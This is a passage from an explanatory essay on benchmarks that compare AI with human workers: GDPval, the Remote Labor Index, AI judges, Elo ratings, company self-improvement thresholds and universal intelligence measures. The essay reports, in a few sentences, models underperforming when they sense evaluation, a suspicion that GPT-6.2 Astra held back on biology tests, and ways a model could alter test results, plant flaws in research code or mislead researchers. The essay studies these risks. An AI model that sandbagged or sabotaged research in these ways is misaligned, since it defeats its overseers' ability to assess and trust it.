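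In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. In the version that Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, several models exceeded 50 percent and the best reached about 74 percent. That model was GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for the research group Epoch AI.

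Because ties count along with wins, 50 percent is a slightly low threshold for equality. Two equally good experts who tied 14 percent of the time would each win 43 percent of the comparisons, and so win or tie 57 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro still scored well above that.

GPT-5.2 Pro was compared on each task with the one expert who had done it, and it matched or beat that expert 74 percent of the time. This does not mean that it outranked 74 percent of experts.

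Work that lost to the expert's could still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the products with which GPT-5 had lost. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 48 percent were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the product although the expert's was stronger. In the other 23 percent, the new experts judged GPT-5's product better.

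This makes a large difference to how useful the model looks. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert has GPT-5 try it once, checks the result and redoes it when it isn't good enough:

time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time (about 4.5 minutes), R is the time for checking (109 minutes), H is the time the expert would need alone (404 minutes), and w is the share of products the expert keeps. They set w to GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent:

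4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

So the expert saves only 44 minutes, even though the model works 90 times as fast. But this assumes that she throws away everything she could have done better herself. If she redid only the unfit products, which make up about 0.61 × 0.29 = 18 percent of the total, the task would take 186 minutes. The model's ability is the same in both calculations, and only the floor has changed. (Neither calculation includes the cost of a disaster that slips through the check. About 3 percent of the losing products were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.)

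OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22 percent fewer tokens, the units of text models write in. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. These gains show that the newer models are better, but an employer can't tell from them how often the work is good enough, because a rise of 6.2 points could start from 30 percent or from 90.

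### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork, an online marketplace. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and kept 240. Each includes a brief, the files needed for the work and the freelancer's finished product. Half of the projects cost $200 or less. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another was to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

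In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three reviewers compare each AI product with the freelancer's. Each reviewer decides whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it, and the majority decides the result. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI passes.

Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement is easy when almost every product fails. Two reviewers who each accepted 3 percent of products at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time.

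At the launch in October 2025, the best system passed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Many of the failed products looked amateurish or had missing files. By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That score was Claude Fable 5's, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 percent. Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, this earlier figure covered 218 of the projects and would have fallen to 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed the rest.

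Part of the rise may come from giving the systems more time, money and tools. The first systems had an hour for each project, as Brand and Burnham report, and a budget of $30. The systems tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other two up to $50. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even though it already had a longer time limit and more software than the first systems, so the newer models probably account for much of the improvement.

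Scale Labs' leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. The best systems of late 2026 would probably do better than 15.8 percent, but people would have to grade their work to find out by how much.

### Why the scores differ

In February 2026 the best score was 74 percent on GDPval and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, so someone who read about only one would get a very different idea of what AI could do depending on which one it was.

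| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Whether the AI's product is better, equal or worse | Whether it is at least as good and a client would accept it |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

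The kind of work probably explains most of the gap. The Index has a lot of multimedia work because its reviewers need products they can look at or listen to, and AI models have generally been weaker at multimedia than at text. The few early successes included writing reports and finding data, which resemble GDPval's tasks. The agents also had to use less capable design software, because they worked on Linux computers, which can't run some of the standard programs, such as Photoshop.

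The length of the projects may also be part of the explanation, but the evidence is mixed. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their results got steadily worse as the tasks got longer. On the Index, success did not fall as human working time rose. Current models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Brand and Burnham suggest that many of the long projects just involve a lot of fiddly details. However, the best model passed only 38 projects, so a moderate effect of length would be hard to detect.

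Graders for GDPval and the Index answer similar questions. Index graders judge whether a product is "at least as good" as the freelancer's, which means it won or tied, and GDPval's 74 percent also counts wins and ties. The Index is somewhat stricter, because two equally bad products would tie on GDPval but a reasonable client would reject both. Its reviewers also know which product is the professional's, which might make them harder on the other one. These differences could lower a score, but they are very unlikely to explain a drop from 74 percent to 4.

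### From tasks to whole jobs

Neither test measures the share of jobs that a machine could take over, which is what Nilsson asked for. Brand and Burnham argue that even top scores wouldn't show that AI could automate a digital profession from start to finish. In both tests, the AI gets complete instructions, works alone and submits its work once. An employee has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, respond to criticism and keep in mind what the rest of the company is doing.

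OpenAI acknowledged much of this in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). For instance, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right document to write. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Both tests also leave out some kinds of work. GDPval counts an occupation as digital if about 60 percent of its tasks don't require physical work, so it can include registered nurses while testing only what they do at a computer. Writing an excellent care plan doesn't show that a model can turn a patient over in bed. The Index excludes physical work, and also tutoring, customer service and anything else that requires direct contact with the client. GDPval's five public tasks per occupation are also far too few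 to judge whether AI could replace lawyers or nurses.

An AI can also do well on single tasks but poorly at a whole job. Suppose an assistant's job has 20 tasks a week and an AI does each one acceptably 95 percent of the time. If failures are independent, the AI completes a week without any only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Whether this matters depends on the work, since a clumsy slide is easy to fix but a missed court deadline may not be.

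Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change people's jobs instead of abolishing them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. This seems likely for the near future, but neither benchmark tests how firms will organize work. A firm might also redesign a job so that the AI's part no longer needs the conversations and context that the tests leave out.

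### An automated judge

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. The agent opened both products in real applications, inspected them and judged whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the agent's strictness using four earlier systems, until it passed about the same share of their work as human reviewers had, 3.3 percent. The Center then tested the agent on work from two newer models without adjusting it again.

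| | Accepted by human reviewers | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human reviewers did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the orders are identical). This figure is rough because there were only six systems, but the judge did place both new models above the old ones and Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5. However, its estimates of how much of their work a client would accept were wrong by a factor of two to three.

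One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why AI judges miss faults in AI work. The job was to produce floor plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to catch this. Today's AI agents are weak at operating 3D software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults that an AI worker leaves in its work.

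A measure can therefore be good for ranking models but bad for deciding whether they meet a minimum. If the judge triples every model's acceptance rate, the order stays the same, so a firm choosing between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would make the same choice as with human reviewers. But if the firm had decided to hand over its design work once AI could do 15 percent of projects acceptably, both models would have met that minimum according to the judge, and neither would have according to the human reviewers.

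The military's 1976 conversion table had the same fault, since it kept applicants in the right order but let in many who were below the minimum.

Adjusting the judge on older systems didn't make it reliable on newer ones. Almost all of the older systems' work was plainly bad, so it included few examples of work that looks professional but isn't. The problem is likely to recur, since each new generation of models produces more convincing work than the judge was adjusted on. The Center still considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, but it has kept human reviewers for measuring the automation rate.

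GDPval's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, has a related weakness. It agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent agreement among the experts themselves, but it did worse when it judged the stronger OpenAI models. Earlier research had found that models often favour their own answers.

### Elo ratings for GDPval

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs a version of GDPval that ranks models against one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes how it makes blind comparisons between pairs of products and turns the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that a judge prefers model A's product to model B's is

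1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two ratings. In the ranking that includes models from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. The scale is anchored to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. A judge should therefore prefer the leader's work to DeepSeek's about 82 percent of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856, and since each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, the order of the top three could be chance.

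The ratings don't set a minimum standard for the work. Only the differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis could add 500 points to every rating without changing any prediction. If every model's work improved to the same degree, the ratings could stay the same, as IQs do when a publisher updates the norms. A rating of 1866 therefore doesn't show whether clients would accept nearly all of a model's work or almost none of it.

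Including human work on the scale helps a little. The Remote Labor Index has its own Elo score, which sets the human professional at 1,000, so a model rated 800 would lose to the professional about three times in four. But losing a comparison doesn't show whether the model's work was good enough to use, as experts found when they re-examined GPT-5's losing products.

### Human work as the standard of quality

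These tests are job-relative in that they use real tasks rather than puzzles designed to distinguish between people. But GDPval and the Index both measure quality by comparing the AI's work with a person's, so the choice of person matters, as it did for the ARC-AGI-3 games. GDPval's experts had at least four years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. The Index's freelancers had each worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork. An AI whose work is judged worse than theirs may still do the job better than many people who hold it.

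A perfect score is also the wrong thing to expect, because even an equally good freelancer would not get one. If she redid all 240 projects, reviewers would find her work at least as good as the first freelancer's about half the time, assuming no ties. Fable 5's 15.8 percent is still far below that, but the gap is about 34 points rather than 84. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly note that their cost estimates ignore the possibility that the expert's own work was unsatisfactory.

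A test of paid work can leave out the comparison with a human product. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain, which makes its scores closer to criterion-referenced ones. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent. People still decided what belongs on the list, though, and a list of facts would be little help in judging an animated advertisement.

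A freelancer's product can be evidence of what a client needs even if it is better than the minimum she would accept. To find that minimum, the reviewers could look at the AI's product alone and say whether they would pay for it, then do the same with the freelancer's. The minimum also depends partly on what else the client can buy. If good logos become nearly free, she may turn down one that she would have paid for in 2025. Other requirements, such as a floor plan matching her bathroom, don't depend on the alternatives.

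## Safety thresholds that compare an AI with a research worker

Some AI companies use comparisons with human jobs to decide how carefully to handle a model. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards apply. Each threshold is a minimum level of ability to cause serious harm. A company takes on extra duties when its model reaches a threshold, unlike a law graduate, who may take clients after reaching the pass mark.

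Safety thresholds reverse the usual incentives of testing. People taking the bar exam want to pass, but a company has reasons to find that its model falls below the threshold, since safeguards cost money and delay releases. A model may also score below its ability if it recognizes that it is being tested. A score that is too low is therefore more dangerous than one that is too high.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three main kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means helping to build better AI. It has two levels, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version rated a model High for self-improvement if its effect equalled giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024.

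OpenAI's definition refers to a job, but it concerns the model's effect on other people's work. A model that could not replace a single engineer would still qualify if it helped every researcher as much as an assistant would. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a different threshold in its 2025 safety policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. That worker is more junior, but requiring full automation makes the threshold stricter in another way. A model that did 95 percent of the junior researcher's work and needed a person for the rest would fall short of Anthropic's threshold, though it might speed up research enough to meet OpenAI's.

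### Why the baseline has a date

Suppose a researcher finished 10 experiments a month in 2024, and an engineer working as her assistant would have raised that to 16. Each year a better model lets her finish two more, so she reaches 12, then 14, then 16. The third model reaches the threshold of helping as much as the assistant would have if her output is compared with 2024. But if the comparison is always with the year before, each model adds only two experiments, and no model would ever reach the threshold, however much research had sped up in total.

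A fixed baseline prevents this, much as the military's fixed sample from 1997 keeps the meaning of a percentile from changing. But the comparison gets harder as the job changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 the median researcher at the company was using coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Directing agents for much of the day changes what a researcher does as well as how fast she does it. She may run experiments that she would never have attempted in 2024, so counting experiments no longer compares the same kind of work. Taking her agents away for a month would not recreate the 2024 baseline either, because she would be out of practice at working without them.

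The 2024 date explicitly applies to the researchers but not to the imaginary assistant. A mid-career engineer hired in late 2026 would use coding agents, the technology whose effect the threshold is supposed to measure. The comparison makes sense only if the assistant works as engineers did in 2024.

One of OpenAI's surveys comes close to measuring the right thing. The company asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents expects six people with agents to do as much as ten without:

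10 / 6 = 1.67

Each of the six gains the equivalent of two thirds of a colleague, which is less than one assistant. The estimate is rough because people may misjudge a trade they will never have to make, and because the colleagues they imagine losing include senior researchers, who may be worth more than an assistant. But the question measures the agents' value in staff, as the threshold does, and people can answer it without having to remember 2024.

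### How GPT-6.2 Astra reached High

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released to the public at that level. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not reach High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the tests used to assess the High level from those that are only informative.

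The company used the same five tests for the previous model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains them in detail.

| Test | What the model has to do | What OpenAI compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of failed experiments | 41 real bugs that took researchers hours or days to fix |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips | A reference program |
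| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model | The original training time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing model in five hours | The untouched model (0) and a professionally tuned one (1) |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | The rank among a set of strong reference solutions |

GPT-6 Astra solved 78.05 percent of the debugging problems, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI described this as below its "indicative threshold" for High.

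On the NanoGPT test, the score is the share of the original training time that the model saves:

score = (t₀ − t) / t₀

Here t₀ is the original training time and t is the new one. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, so training takes 27.62 percent of the original time and is about 3.6 times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls the new model's result on this test "a huge jump".

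Even high scores had to be interpreted. The 2025 definition is about how much a model helps every researcher at the company, and none of the five tests measures that. A percentile among reference solutions to competition problems is a population-relative score, and it gives little information about how a model compares with a mid-career engineer. OpenAI warned that speeding up a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a very large one. Calling a threshold "indicative" also leaves room for judgement about scores on either side of it.

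OpenAI has been more open about where its thresholds for dangerous biology come from. It gave 12 experts with PhDs a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as its indicative threshold. A threshold meant to track a danger can therefore depend on how well a dozen particular people did on a test. For some harder tests with no obvious human comparison, OpenAI combined internal discussion with a survey of 14 outside experts. This approach has some of the same strengths and weaknesses as the panels that set pass marks for lawyers.

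Mowshowitz thinks the five self-improvement tests are too few to give a good picture on their own, but good enough when combined with people's experience of using the model inside the company. This is plausible, because researchers who work with a model every day may notice abilities or failures that a test misses, much as the Marine drill instructors doubted the inflated scores. But the researchers, unlike the instructors, work for the company that wants to sell the model.

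Another reason for caution is that a model may hold back on tests. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and he suspects that it held back on the biology tests. Holding back on the self-improvement tests would have made little difference, because the model reached High anyway, but it could cause a later model to be rated below a threshold that it actually meets.

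### What the company has to do

Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement triggered security controls. High ratings in biology and cybersecurity also required safeguards against misuse by outsiders before release. The difference makes sense because the company's own staff are best placed to speed up AI research with a model.

A test at release comes late, because a model can start speeding up research, or damaging it, as soon as employees get access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its coding tool, it checked the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the tasks models are doing and can stop them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model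 moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says its new requirements slow releases.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the older framework, sets out the company's risk procedures for California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

### TasteVal's two baselines

A direct test of research ability needs to separate a researcher's ideas from the programming that carries them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this by splitting the work between two AI agents. The model under test acts as the Researcher, describing experiments in words and interpreting the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts attempted the same tasks with the same coding agent, so neither side gained an advantage by programming faster.

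The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of work on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, spread over at most 120 hours.

Every task has a weak baseline and an expert one. The weak, or naive, baseline is a submission that took no research judgement and that any serious attempt should beat. For the expert baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, had at least two of them try each task, and kept the best attempt. They then rescaled each final score:

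relative score = (model − naive) / (expert − naive)

Suppose the naive submission gets 50 points on some task, the expert 70 and the model 60. On the rescaled measure the model scores 0.5, because it made half of the expert's improvement over the naive submission. Dividing its points by the expert's would give 86 percent, which makes the model look nearly expert even though the naive submission would get 71 percent. Using the naive submission as a baseline gives the scale a meaningful zero, which an IQ does not have, and stops a model from getting credit for points that need no skill. The expert baseline relates the score to human work. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether a gain of 10 points would take a person a morning or was the best that anyone had managed.

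Neither baseline determines where a safety threshold should be. A model that scores 0.5 could still speed up research a great deal if it were cheap enough to run in thousands of copies. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on the test, cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. A company might also find its safety checks adequate for a model somewhat better than an expert, and set the threshold above 1.

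Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure, the compute multiplier, is more useful for that decision. It compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours on the chip and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2, and using the model has the same effect on those experiments as hardware twice as fast. A company could estimate how much acceleration its safety work can withstand and derive a multiplier from that.

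Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably did better than the experts. Claude Fable 5.1, scored on the seven tasks it did not refuse, had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. If the threshold were equality with an expert, we could not tell with confidence from this test whether Fable 5.1 was above or below it.

The choice of measure also affects how soon models reach a threshold. Since December 2025 the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months. A series of models starting at 2.3 times the expert would reach four times the expert in about two and a half months at the first rate and in nearly a year at the second.

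The expert baseline also depends on design choices. It uses the best attempt, which sets a higher standard than a typical expert would. The experts had a modern coding agent to run their experiments, but they could not use AI to design them or interpret the results, so in that respect they were more like researchers in 2024 than in late 2026. The tasks are easy to check and give quick feedback, unlike much research. Neither the experts nor Opus 5.5 had to decide which problem was worth studying, so Opus 5.5's result does not show that it could do a researcher's whole job.

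### Is "an engineer's work" too loose to test?

The best reason to compare a model with a research worker is that the ability to do research is close to what causes the risk. OpenAI wants thresholds to show when models are capable enough to pose a real danger of severe harm, and warns that self-improvement could make AI harder for people to control. If AI does more of the research, new models may arrive faster than people can test them.

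A model that does a researcher's work also gets a researcher's access. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes how a model could alter test results, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. These actions might look like ordinary work and affect the safety of later models. Knowing that a model beats the average adult, or that somebody has declared it AGI, would do little to help predict when it could do these things.

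An engineer's work consists of many tasks, and AI does some of them far better than others. In OpenAI's figures, agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them and 25 percent in writing the code that serves models to users. If an engineer's tasks were split 60, 20 and 20 percent among the three, the agents would succeed at 59 percent of her work. If she mostly wrote serving code and the split were 20, 20 and 60 percent, they would succeed at 38 percent. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same model matches "a mid-career research engineer" simply because they had different engineers in mind.

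Anthropic's phrase "fully automate" avoids some of this, since one important task that the model cannot do shows that it falls short. But a model can stay below this threshold while it takes over most of the research. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October 2026. A company would want to respond to a change like that well before the rate reached 100 percent.

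OpenAI has responded by using more kinds of evidence. It dropped one older self-improvement test because models were scoring too close to the maximum, and another because some of its problems were unsolvable. It replaced them with longer and more realistic tasks. It also publishes figures on how its own research is changing, which it calls a "broader, though still partial, picture". It argues that the law should require AI companies to report such indicators.

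A company can also treat doubtful cases as if they were above the threshold. In July OpenAI said it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, which does not require proof that they reached that level. If a company does this consistently, a vague threshold mostly leads to some unnecessary safeguards, which is better than missing a dangerous model. But the company that writes the definition also decides which cases are doubtful, and outsiders cannot repeat tests that depend on OpenAI's private experiments and chips.

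## Scales built from the difficulty of tasks

A research engineer's job is hard to define, and "human level" depends on which humans were tested. Some researchers have tried to avoid both problems by starting with the tasks. They work out how complex or difficult each task is, then describe a person or machine by the tasks it can do.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for a human, a dog, a fly or a chess computer. They ruled out anything like an IQ because an IQ is a rank, and ranks work badly for machines. One machine can outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes whenever someone builds a better one.

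Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always "one", but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think nearly any game, test or problem fits this pattern.

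The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits normally have no such shortcut.
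- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. The test-writer counts 10 as correct only because the rule behind it is simpler.

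Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment could have an enormously complicated structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that did nothing would succeed there, but the environment would have a tiny weight because of its complexity.

### A chess program and a simple learner

This example uses a world with only three environments: "alternate" and "slide", both from Legg and Hutter, and chess. In "alternate", the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. In "slide", it earns a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide, nothing for climbing, and a larger reward for sliding down. The program lengths below are invented, and real ones would be far longer.

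| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Chess program: 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1.0/64 = 0.053

Learner: 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.0/64 = 0.275

The learner scores about five times as high, although it is hopeless at chess. Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

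Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might come close to a human's score.

### Objections to the formula

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

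Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence, roughly, as one with no pattern. Nobody can look for every possible pattern, so in practice people check for many and accept that they may miss one. If they defined "random" as passing those checks, somebody could design a patterned sequence that passed them all.

A usable test could sample some environments and replace K with a measure that a computer can calculate, such as one that also counts how long a program takes to run. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already built a narrower test, the C-Test, from letter series with calculated complexities. The series "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g) has a complexity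 of 12. People have taken the C-Test with sensible results, but it tests only the ability to spot patterns, not the ability to act.

The more serious objection is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, as Legg and Hutter put it, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose the reference machine has the rules of chess built in. Chess might then take 1 bit to describe, "alternate" 4 and "slide" 5:

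Chess program: 0.1/16 + 0.1/32 + 1.0/2 = 0.509

Learner: 0.8/16 + 0.6/32 + 0.0/2 = 0.069

Now the chess program is far ahead, and neither agent has changed.

The standard reply is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines can't add more than that length to any environment's complexity. This is true, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a translation program of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter accept that rankings can change. They suggest allowing only very simple reference machines, which would exclude one with chess built in, and they expect the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They admit that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one machine. Until somebody does, the choice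 of machine has the same effect as Majumdar's mix of tasks, because it determines how much each kind of success counts.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The argument from Occam's razor does seem to have a gap. Preferring simple explanations may be a good way to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, but it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment is worth more. Still, anyone who wants a single score for infinitely many environments has to give some of them more weight than others.

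The weights make the score almost useless to an employer. A program that described the work of an ambulance station would surely be thousands of bits long, so its weight would be less than 2^(−1000). An agent's universal intelligence would therefore be the same to hundreds of decimal places whether it was perfect or hopeless at dispatching.

### Human levels on a universal scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, applies this measure to AI beyond human level. It treats intelligence as a continuum that ends with AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the highest possible score but that no computer can run. However, it defines the levels it names below AIXI by comparison with people. It uses AGI to mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, to mean one that outperforms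 large groups of experts at virtually everything people do.

They say a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should finish perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could ever be shown to exceed them. OpenAI's comparison with its researchers of 2024 addresses a milder form of the same difficulty.

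Genewein and colleagues say they don't need precise thresholds for their purposes, because the distance between their AGI and their ASI is so large. That is reasonable in a paper about how AI might get from one to the other, but it leaves the universal measure with no levels of its own between zero and the unreachable maximum. They also acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not matter much for a system that has to be useful in the real world.

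### ADeLe's 18 scales

A more practical approach uses several scales instead of a single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales of what it demands. The collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

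Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and a written guide gives examples for every level. The levels of knowledge correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. Length has its own scale because making a question longer can make it harder without requiring more ability. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't take better arithmetic.

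Rating by hand would have been very slow, so Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, use the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

An AI system's level on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, had a level of 4.3 in natural science and got 62 percent of the relevant questions right. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower its percentage to below 40 but leave its level at 4.3. This partly answers Glass's complaint about the reading test on which "girl" was so much easier than "firm". The level also doesn't depend on how any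 other system performs, so it is criterion-referenced.

A profile of levels can show why a system fails, which an average would hide. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low, and its strength on the third won't help.

### Predicting success on new tasks

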